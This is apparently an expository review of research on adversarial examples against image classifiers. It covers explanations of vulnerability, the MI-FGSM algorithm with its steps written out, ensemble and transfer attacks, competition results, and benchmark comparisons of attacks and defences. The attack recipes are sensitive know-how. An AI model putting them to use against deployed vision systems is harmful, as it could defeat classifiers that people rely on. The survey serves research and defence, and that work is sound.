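Three of the models were chosen to test rival explanations of adversarial examples. If the examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks trained from different random starting points should have removed most of them. It did not, and perturbations computed against just one of the twelve still gave the averaged networks an error rate of 87.9%. Another explanation was that a model trained to capture what digits look like, and not only to tell them apart, would reject altered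 ones. The MP-DBM is trained this way and misclassifies only 0.88% of ordinary test digits, but it did worse under attack than the maxout network.

The team included the RBF (radial basis function) network because it is far from linear. Each of its units responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern. The attack still caused errors on more than half of the digits, but the network's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits, so a system could reject those answers as too uncertain. The result fits the linear explanation, but the RBF network is a poor practical alternative because it doesn't generalise well. When the team tried deeper networks with similar units, every one that was nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its own training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also vulnerable to adversarial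 examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved a single image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction. Past a certain distance, the network gave the same wrong label over a wide range of ε, which is strong evidence against the suggestion that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets. The scores followed long straight segments, but this is weaker evidence for linearity. A maxout network computes only weighted sums and maximums, so its scores follow straight segments along any line. Only the length of the segments is informative, and the plot covers one image and one small network.

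### Why networks make the same mistakes

The linear explanation also suggests why adversarial images transfer between networks. If these images fill a broad region on the far side of a boundary, any large enough perturbation that points roughly along the gradient will work. A perturbation computed on one network will probably point roughly along another network's gradient too. Goodfellow and colleagues further proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier for that task. That classifier's weights barely depend on which images it was trained on, so the networks should even give the same wrong label.

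They tested this by altering digits to fool a maxout network, then giving the same digits to the linear softmax classifier and the RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Guessing at random among the nine wrong labels would produce a match 11% of the time.

The gap of 30 points between the linear and the nonlinear model supports the hypothesis. But the RBF network's agreement is also far above chance, and it agreed with the softmax classifier about as often (53.6%). Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so if an altered 4 is no longer classified as a 4, many kinds of classifier will probably call it a 9. The team concludes only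 that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, not all of them.

### Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

Because the total is εmn, the danger grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, only if everything else stays the same. Tanay and Griffin object that the score of the unaltered image, w·x, is also a sum over n inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, this score grows with n too, and εmn stays the same size relative to it.

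They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both norms correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

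*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the sum differently. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is 1/√n, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass through the layers. The total is then proportional to εn/√n, or ε√n. Going from MNIST's 784 inputs to 150,528 therefore increases the effect about 14 times, instead of the 192 times that weights of constant size would give. The paper proves that the same square-root growth holds in deep ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

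The two corrections differ, one leaving no growth with n and the other leaving √n, because the score of the unaltered image behaves differently in each case. Tanay and Griffin's weights form a smooth pattern that matches the digits, so the contributions to the unaltered score reinforce each other, just as the perturbation's do. Random weights have no relation to the image, so the contributions to its score largely cancel, while the perturbation's still reinforce each other. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the output of such an untrained network. The step's length is about 1/√n of the input's, or 0.26% for 150,528 inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other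 activation functions.

Trained networks fall somewhere in between. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a separate network at each size. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components grew in proportion to √n, so the networks trained on larger images were easier to fool, although just as accurate on unaltered images. Training that penalised sensitivity to the pixels weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

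*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that enlarging MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a b by b block of identical pixels can't make the task harder in principle. A classifier can average each block and pass the result to an ordinary MNIST classifier. Averaging shrinks the L2 norm of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the attacker needs a perturbation b times as large, which is the same change per pixel. Networks trained in the ordinary way still became much easier to fool as b increased, so the training caused the problem rather than the number of pixels.

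In the same study, the content of the images mattered more than the number of input values. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 input values, CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The study's proposed explanation is that photographs are more varied than digits, so each class is spread over a more complicated region of the input space.

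Real photographs contain more detail at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes and attacked a wide range of networks, including some built to be robust. Larger images could be misclassified with smaller perturbations, measured by the average squared change per pixel. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a modestly larger perturbation, and the difference shrank as the images grew, which suggests that targeted attacks will not be much harder on large images.

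Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that real image classes occupy a share of the space of possible images that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. This weakens one popular explanation of the trend, which rests on several mathematical proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. Those proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space, so they don't apply directly to real classes. The team leaves open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

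Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a different geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from images of random noise and adjusted them by gradient steps until a model confidently assigned them to a chosen class, then measured how many directions these images varied in. For CLIP, the images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a given kind. If the set of images that a model classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is bound to be close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets extended in fewer directions were more robust.

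This describes the problem well but may not explain it, because the high dimension could be partly a consequence of the closeness it is meant to explain. If every class is close to every point, a few gradient steps are enough to turn noise into a "cat", and the resulting images will vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did. CLIP gave the same result for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so the measurement depends little on what the model has learned about bedrooms.

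### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each 100-by-100-pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the black half grey before the label changes, and by then a person would no longer call it black either. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together do not guarantee adversarial examples.

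They proposed that the angle of the decision boundary matters instead. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. A boundary can tilt far along a direction in which images hardly vary, and every ordinary image will still keep its label.

Suppose each image has two features. Feature a is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. Feature b carries no information and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of a is always right, and an attacker must change a by more than 1 to change its answer. Another classifier uses the sign of a + 100b. On ordinary images, 100b is typically about 0.1 in size, so this classifier is also almost always right. But an attacker can flip its answer by changing b by slightly more than 0.01. The second classifier's boundary is about a hundred times closer to the data, though tests on ordinary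 images would not reveal the difference.

Tanay and Griffin measure the boundary's tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. In one of their examples, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the narrow direction changes only 0.2% of the labels.

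Overfitting during training can produce such a tilt. When the team replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, a classifier with suitable regularisation (a limit on how closely it may fit the training data) tilted by only 3 degrees and still had only very weak adversarial examples. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted even the noise images and tilted by 87 degrees. Faint, grainy perturbations like those that work on GoogLeNet could then fool it. On MNIST 3s and 7s, reducing the regularisation step by step raised the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

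This also explains a difference that the 2014 paper does not discuss. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the perturbation for their logistic regression model is not recognisably related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin reply that it looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, as expected of a classifier with little tilt. It is also large and easy to see. The linear model's adversarial examples may therefore be a milder problem than the invisible ones that affect deep networks, and so weaker evidence that the two have a common cause.

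Tilting is a less certain explanation for deep networks, because Tanay and Griffin worked out the theory only for flat boundaries. They suggest that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same overfitting. Some evidence counts against this. Networks that overfit different training images should make different mistakes, yet many of the enlarged perturbations in the 2013 study transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. The untrained networks in Bubeck and colleagues' proof were also vulnerable, though they had not fitted any data. Tilting doesn't require overfitting, however, and later researchers have kept the geometric idea. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

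### How far a network stays linear

The last premise of the 2014 argument is that networks are linear enough for a single gradient step to cause misclassifications. If they were exactly linear, doubling the maximum perturbation would double the change in the scores, and accuracy would fall steadily towards zero as the perturbation grew.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM on the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The smallest budget, two brightness levels out of 255, cut accuracy by half. Raising the budget to 32 levels made almost no further difference. Beyond that, accuracy fell slowly to nearly zero at 128 levels, but by then people could not recognise the images either.

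In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the same three researchers report results for a one-step attack that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was 78.4% on unaltered images. Under attack it was 30.8% at a budget of two levels, 27.2% at four and at eight, and 29.5% at sixteen. Raising the budget from two levels to sixteen lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, although many small steps towards the same label lowered it to 0.7% at sixteen levels. The network was highly vulnerable at every budget, but the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the most damaging changes further from that image.

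Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far the straight-line approximation can be trusted. They moved ImageNet photographs along fixed directions and compared the actual change in seven encoders' embeddings with the change predicted from the gradients. In random directions, the actual change for the median image differed from the prediction by more than 10% at a typical change of 0.05 brightness levels per pixel for CLIP and 0.31 for DINOv2, the most linear of the seven. An ordinary image file can't record changes this small.

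The approximation was worst in the direction an encoder is most sensitive to. At a change of slightly more than one level, the embeddings moved at most about 18% as far as predicted, and CLIP's moved only about 2%. The figure of 47 in the worked example therefore applies only to the linear model and would be a very bad estimate for a real network at 8/255.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also examined two published methods that rely on the linear approximation. ODIN, a technique for detecting unfamiliar images, takes a single gradient-sign step of 0.36 levels, much like FGSM with a tiny budget. In four ImageNet classifiers, this step moved the network's score in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. DeepFool, an attack, steps just past the point where the approximation places the nearest boundary. If the network were linear,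 the first step would always change the label, but it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier.

These measurements and the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and found that the average size of the input gradient almost completely determined how often attacks of about one brightness level succeeded. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability is mostly a first-order effect, meaning that the gradient accounts for most of it. A network with steeper gradients can still be easier to fool than another, even if the gradient overestimates the effect of a given step in both.

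The 2014 argument therefore predicts the direction of an attack more reliably than its size. Small changes add up when their signs are well chosen, while random ones cancel, and a single gradient supplies enough of the right signs to fool most undefended classifiers. That is a good reason to use FGSM, but the attack's success doesn't prove that a network is linear. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) nevertheless treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of more linear behaviour. The classifier for half-black and half-white images is a counterexample, because it is exactly linear but a small FGSM step never fools it. The drop also depends on how steep the gradient is and how close the decision boundary is. An attacker can do much better by recomputing the gradient after every small step, because it is accurate only over a very short distance.

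## Repeated steps, momentum and ensembles of models

In 2017, an attacker without access to the target network could create images on a surrogate using either a single FGSM step or many steps. A single step often failed even on the surrogate. Many steps nearly always fooled the surrogate, but the resulting images seldom fooled other networks, and did so less often than single-step images. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) removed much of this trade-off with a small change to the many-step attack.

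### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues had introduced the many-step version of FGSM, known as I-FGSM, in 2016. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))

for T steps, where α is the size of each step. If α = ε/T, the perturbation can't exceed the budget, because a pixel that moves the same way every time ends up exactly ε from where it started. An attacker who prefers larger steps has to clip the image after each one. For a pixel with a brightness of 100 and a budget of 16 levels, clipping moves anything below 84 back to 84 and anything above 116 back to 116.

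*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017) used a closely related method called projected gradient descent (PGD). The "projection" is the clipping, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so separate runs can reach different peaks of the loss. This helps show whether a defended model has a weak spot anywhere near an image, but it doesn't seem to help transfer. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested I-FGSM and PGD in many combinations with other techniques, and PGD usually did slightly worse.

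### A running sum of gradients

Dong and colleagues borrowed momentum, a standard technique for training networks. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack follows a running sum of all the gradients so far. Their method, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), works as follows:

1. Set α = ε/T, x₀ = x and g₀ = 0, where g is the running sum.
2. Compute the input gradient ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) at the current image.
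3. Update the sum: gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁.
4. Move every pixel: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁).
5. Go back to line 2 until T steps are complete, then return the image.

Line 3 divides the gradient by its L1 norm because Dong and colleagues noticed that the gradient's scale varies greatly from one step to the next. Without the division, a step with an unusually large gradient would dominate the sum. They write that any other measure of length would also work. I-FGSM does not need this normalisation because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, which discards the scale.

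Suppose that, in a toy image with only a few pixels, the normalised gradient for one pixel is +0.5 at the first step, −0.4 at the second and +0.5 at the third. I-FGSM raises the pixel's value, lowers it and raises it again, so after three steps the value has changed by only a third of the budget. With μ = 1, the running sums in MI-FGSM are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. All are positive, so MI-FGSM raises the value at every step and uses the whole budget.

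The decay factor μ sets how much the older gradients count. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it weights all the normalised gradients equally. With μ = 0.5, the sums in the example become 0.5, −0.15 and 0.425, and the pixel steps back and forth as it does under I-FGSM. Values above 1 give the most weight to the earliest gradients. By the tenth step at μ = 2, the first gradient counts 512 times as much as the latest one, so the attack largely repeats its first step and resembles FGSM.

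### Results on ImageNet

The team tested the method on seven networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven classified correctly. Four networks had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The other three were defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, and the many-step attacks took ten steps of 1.6 levels each.

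The table gives the percentage of images that each network got wrong when Inception v3 was the surrogate.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 to 11.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 to 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 to 15.2 |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate on each of the three undefended targets without reducing it on the surrogate. Most of the images still failed to fool the defended networks. The pattern was similar with the other surrogates, though I-FGSM did worse than FGSM less consistently than in the table. Among the twelve pairings of different undefended networks, I-FGSM did better than FGSM in two, both with Inception v3 as the target.

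Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, again using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Transfer rose as the decay factor increased from 0 to about 1, then fell as it increased to 2. When they increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's transfer gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They also measured the cosine similarity between successive updates and found that MI-FGSM's direction was steadier than I-FGSM's. The design almost guarantees this, since two successive running sums share all but one of their gradients. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the direction, but doesn't show that this steadiness improves transfer.

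They also tried budgets from 1 to 40 levels, with steps of one level each. On the surrogate, FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. On ResNet-152, the success rates of all three attacks rose roughly linearly with the budget. MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so it could reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation.

### Attacking several networks at once

An attacker can also use several surrogates. Liu, Chen, Liu and Song had proposed this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), on the reasoning that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They averaged the networks' predicted probabilities and attacked the average. Dong and colleagues compared three places at which to combine K networks, with weights wₖ that add up to 1:

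- predictions: average the probabilities, Σ wₖpₖ(x), and compute one loss from the result,
- loss: compute each network's loss separately and average them, Σ wₖJₖ(x, y),
- logits: average the raw class scores, Σ wₖlₖ(x), then apply one softmax and compute one loss.

They attacked three of the four undefended networks together and tested the images on the fourth. Averaging the networks' logits gave better transfer than averaging their predictions or losses in every comparison. With Inception v3 held out, MI-FGSM fooled it on 87.9% of images using logits, 83.3% using predictions and 81.9% using losses, compared with 69.8% using the best single surrogate. For the other three held-out networks, the success rates using logits were 81.2%, 76.5% and 69.6%.

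Dong and colleagues suggest that logits carry finer detail about each network's output. Averaging them may also help because it spreads the attack more evenly across the networks. Suppose two networks choose between two classes. Network A's logit for the correct class is 6 higher than for the other class, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.75%. Network B gives it 50%. If the attacker averages losses, the combined loss is about 200 times as sensitive to a change in B's logits as to a change in A's. For averaged predictions, the ratio is about 100. In both cases the attack concentrates on B, which is already close to being fooled, and neglects A. With averaged logits, the combined loss is equally sensitive to both, so the attack keeps working on A as well.

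The team then ran 20-step attacks on six of the seven networks, holding out each of the three defended networks in turn. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out networks on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, compared with 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% for I-FGSM. These results damaged the reputation of the best defence then available for ImageNet. However, the six attacked networks always included the other two defended ones, which were similar to the target. An attacker with only ordinary networks would probably have done worse.

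### The 2017 competition

Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. The organisers held back 5,000 ImageNet-like photographs, ran every attack on them with budgets of 4 to 16 levels, and tested every defence on the resulting images. Attackers could not query the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

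The winning untargeted entry was MI-FGSM with ten steps, a decay factor of 1 and averaged logits from eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the defence of that name, reports that the organisers used its Inception-ResNet v2 model as a baseline defence. Dong and colleagues had the same model among their eight surrogates, and some contestants built their defences on top of it. The attackers therefore had direct access to part of those defences, so their success did not come purely from transfer to unknown models.

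The winning defence was a denoiser, a network trained to undo the effect of the perturbation. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained it on 14 kinds of attack, most of them many-step attacks on ensembles. They placed denoisers in front of four networks and averaged their logits.

The scores depended heavily on whether the organisers looked at the average or the worst case. The best attacks fooled the defences up to 78% of the time on average, but for every attack there was at least one defence that it fooled no more than 34% of the time. The best defences classified over 90% of all the adversarial images correctly, yet *Ensemble Adversarial Training* notes that the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case score randomly perturbed each image before passing it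 to the public baseline model. It kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, including those computed directly on that baseline.

Contestants had to publish their code so that entrants in the next round could build on it. *CAAD 2018* (Alzantot, 2018) describes a follow-up competition with nearly identical rules, in which Alzantot's team won both attack tracks.

### Does a perturbation overfit its surrogate?

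Dong and colleagues explain their results by comparing an attack to training. They argue that a perturbation can overfit the surrogate, just as a network can overfit its training images and do badly on new ones. Different networks have similar decision boundaries near a given photograph, but each also has small regions where it alone makes mistakes. I-FGSM follows the steepest direction at each step, so it easily ends up in one of these regions. FGSM instead "underfits", because its single step relies on the straight-line approximation. On this view, momentum carries the image past the surrogate's own error regions, and adding surrogates works like adding training data.

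The ensemble results support the overfitting account better than the momentum results do. With a single surrogate, I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM. With three surrogates and averaged logits, it transferred better in all four cases, for example 72.1% against 45.7% on Inception v3. The overfitting account predicts this change, since extra steps should reduce transfer when they fit one network closely and improve it when they fit what several networks have in common.

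The team also mentions that momentum may help simply because it makes the L2 norm of the perturbation larger. In the toy example, MI-FGSM moved the pixel three times as far from its starting value as I-FGSM did, with the same budget. Across a whole image, I-FGSM's reversals leave much of the budget unused.

Size can't be the whole explanation. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full ε, so no attack with the same L-infinity limit can have a noticeably larger L2 norm, yet MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images and FGSM on only 28.2%. Size may still account for a good part of the gap between MI-FGSM and I-FGSM. The paper's appendix repeats the attacks with a limit on the L2 norm itself, and the version with momentum again did better, fooling Inception v4 on 67.6% of images compared with 39.9% for I-FGSM. But the limit applies to the total length of the steps, and the steps of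 I-FGSM's L2 version partly cancel out, so its final perturbation may again have been smaller. The paper doesn't compare the two at the same final size, which would be a decisive test.

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 transfer attacks under the same L-infinity limit. By five measures of visibility, almost all the attacks changed the images more noticeably than PGD did, which is another reason to pay attention to the size of the perturbation.

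Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, blame the step size instead. When they transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, I-FGSM's success peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after twenty. MI-FGSM also declined with more steps, contrary to what the 2017 tests with up to ten steps suggested. They point out that because sign(g) equals g/|g|, moving a pixel by α sign(g) is the same as following the ordinary gradient with a step size of α/|g|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. The gradient is small near a peak, so the attack overshoots because it takes its largest relative steps where it should take smaller ones.

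To fix this, they prevent each pixel's effective step size from ever increasing. Adding this constraint to MI-FGSM raised its success rate on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, but the gain on a network called PiT was only 0.2 points. They prove the corrected method converges, but the proof assumes the loss has a single smooth peak within the budget. They also tuned an extra step-size multiplier for their version while leaving MI-FGSM at its usual settings, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

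Tuning can greatly change how attacks compare. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, used VGG-16 as the surrogate and searched for each attack's best settings. With the customary ten steps, I-FGSM averaged 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6%. At their best settings they reached 51.6% and 56.7%, which cuts momentum's lead from almost 20 points to about 5. Much of the advantage reported since 2017 therefore comes from comparing the two attacks at a number of steps that suits only MI-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues agree with the original paper on the decay factor, finding that 1.0 or 1.2 works best.

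### Later techniques

Researchers soon proposed other ways to improve transfer, many of which build on MI-FGSM. Nesterov steps are the smallest change. The attack computes the gradient at xₜ + αμgₜ, where the running sum would move the image, instead of at xₜ. If the sum is about to move the image too far, the gradient at the new point can correct the direction one step earlier.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced input diversity. Before each gradient computation, the attack resizes the image to a random size and pads it back to a fixed one. A perturbation that works only when every pixel lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters fails under these changes, so the attack has to find one that tolerates them. In effect, each random resizing turns the surrogate into a slightly different network, which gives the attacker an ensemble with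 little extra computation. Combined with momentum, the method had an average success rate of 73.0% against the three top defences of the 2017 competition and three of its official baselines.

The translation-invariant attack applies the same idea to shifted copies of the image. To avoid computing a gradient for every shift, it smooths a single gradient by averaging each entry with its neighbours. Variance tuning samples the gradient at random points around the current image and uses these gradients to correct the step.

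Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred attacks under the same conditions, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which most of the attacks fool almost every time. The table excludes ResNet-50 and averages the paper's results separately for the seven other undefended networks and the five defences. The last four attacks in the table build on momentum or other ways of combining many gradients.

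| Attack | Undefended networks (%) | Defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| I-FGSM | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Nesterov steps | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| Translation invariance | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Input diversity | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Variance tuning | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| OPS (2025) | 96.5 | 82.0 |

The old ranking of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM still holds on these newer networks. Nesterov steps add little. Translation invariance lowers success on undefended networks and raises it on defences, so testing only one kind of target would be misleading. The figures for defences need some caution because they count every wrong answer, including any that a model would have given without an attack. Against the adversarially trained model, the first seven attacks in the table score between 39.7% and 41.9%, which probably reflects that model's ordinary errors more than the attacks.

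OPS, which optimises the perturbation over randomly chosen transformations, performs far better than the others. Attacks computed on a single ResNet-50 now fool most undefended classifiers nearly every time at this budget. In 2017, attacks needed an ensemble of models to come close to that result.

### How much of the progress is real

Many published gains shrink when the comparison is fair. Li and colleagues tested ten networks as both surrogates and targets, on 5,000 images that all ten classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tried momentum, Nesterov steps and a further variant, each with the same set of random changes to the input. The targets' average accuracy was 42.46%, 42.45% and 42.42% respectively, so the choice between the three makes practically no difference once the attack varies its input.

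The random changes mattered far more. Under plain I-FGSM with 100 steps, the targets still classified 91.6% of the images correctly, about 49 points more than under the best combination. This somewhat overstates the combination's advantage, since I-FGSM performs worst with so many steps, but momentum alone never produced a gap that large.

Variance tuning computes 20 extra gradients per step, so Li and colleagues compared it with a simple baseline that adds random noise to the input and averages the same number of gradients. The baseline did better. The same happened with two other methods that had seemed to depend on more elaborate ideas. Averaging gradients probably accounts for most of the improvement from all three methods.

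Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about input diversity, a method from 2018. Papers on later methods of the same type had used several copies of the image per step for the new method but only one for input diversity. When all the methods used the same number of copies, input diversity outperformed every later method of its type in the study. The study covers attacks published up to 2023, so it doesn't contradict the high figures for newer methods such as OPS.

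Ensembles remain one of the most reliable ways to improve these attacks. Wang and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on four vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the attack fooled them on 22.8% of images on average. Adding three more surrogates, none of them a transformer, raised the average to 54.4%.

More elaborate ways of combining the surrogates have a weaker record. Under the benchmark's common settings, the common-weakness attack fooled the same four transformers on only 39.7% of images. It looks for a perturbation where the loss is high and nearly flat for every surrogate, and where the surrogates' separate peaks lie close together, because a narrow peak in one network's loss may be missing or slightly displaced in another's, while a broad plateau is more likely to overlap. AdaEA and SVRE, which adjust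 the surrogates' weights or gradients during the attack, scored 54.1% and 54.2%, no better than weighting the surrogates equally.

Wang and colleagues' own figures mostly don't show that adaptive methods outperform equal weighting, although the researchers write that they do. Tao and colleagues also found that MI-FGSM with equal weights transferred slightly better than AdaEA and SVRE. The common-weakness attack may do better with settings chosen for it, because all these attacks are so sensitive to the number and size of their steps.

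A more elaborate approach did well in two separate benchmarks. It fine-tunes a surrogate once, samples many slightly different versions of the network from the result, and attacks them together. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this fooled the four transformers on 71% of images. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered the targets' accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 35.7% for their best combination on an unmodified ResNet-50.

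The type of surrogate also matters. Li and colleagues often got their best results with vision transformers. One attack computed on a transformer reduced accuracy to between 28% and 37% on older and newer convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. The same attack computed on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reduced accuracy on transformers to between 37% and 48%.

### Forcing a chosen label

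Nearly all of these figures count any wrong answer as a success. Targeted transfer, which requires a label the attacker chose, was much harder in 2017. Dong and colleagues had to triple the allowed change per pixel to 48 levels, almost a fifth of the brightness range, and attack six networks at once. Even then, the undefended network they held out gave the chosen label for only 11.4% to 17.6% of images. Momentum had at least roughly doubled the success rate in every case, but the rate stayed below 1% for the defended networks, which the team left as an open problem.

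By 2026, targeted attacks from a single ResNet-50 succeeded far more often with a third of that budget. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best method against undefended networks was L2T, which runs for 300 steps and learns what transformations to apply at each one. It produced the chosen label on an average of 77.6% of images across the seven other undefended networks, ranging from 41.5% on one vision transformer to 93.6% on another. Against the adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 0.2% of images. Almost every other targeted attack also stayed below 1% against that network, but OPS reached 45.2%, so the network's resistance depends on the attack.

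## Non-robust features and superposition as explanations

Better attacks don't explain why small changes fool networks, or why the same changes fool several networks at once. According to the linear argument of 2014, small changes work because tiny effects add up over many pixels. This doesn't explain why a network that has learned to recognise pandas should respond to those particular changes. Two later accounts offer possible explanations, one based on non-robust features in the training images and the other on superposition, a way networks store what they have learned.

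### Patterns that predict but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. A faint texture that tends to occur in pictures of cats is as good a clue as ears or a tail. If a small perturbation can reverse that texture, the classifier is vulnerable, even though it has learned something true about cats.

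The paper defines these patterns for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is

- useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero,
- robustly useful if that average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image within the budget to make y·f(x) as low as possible,
- useful but non-robust if it is useful on ordinary images but the attacker can push the average below zero.

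Suppose a feature f averages 0.5 for cats (labelled y = +1) and −0.5 for dogs (y = −1), so that y·f(x) averages 0.5. If the budget lets an attacker shift f by 0.1, the average falls to 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3, and the feature on average indicates the wrong animal.

### Training on mislabelled images

To show that ordinary photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all look mislabelled:

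1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and run a targeted PGD attack towards it, with an L2 budget of 0.5. This is a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels per value.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
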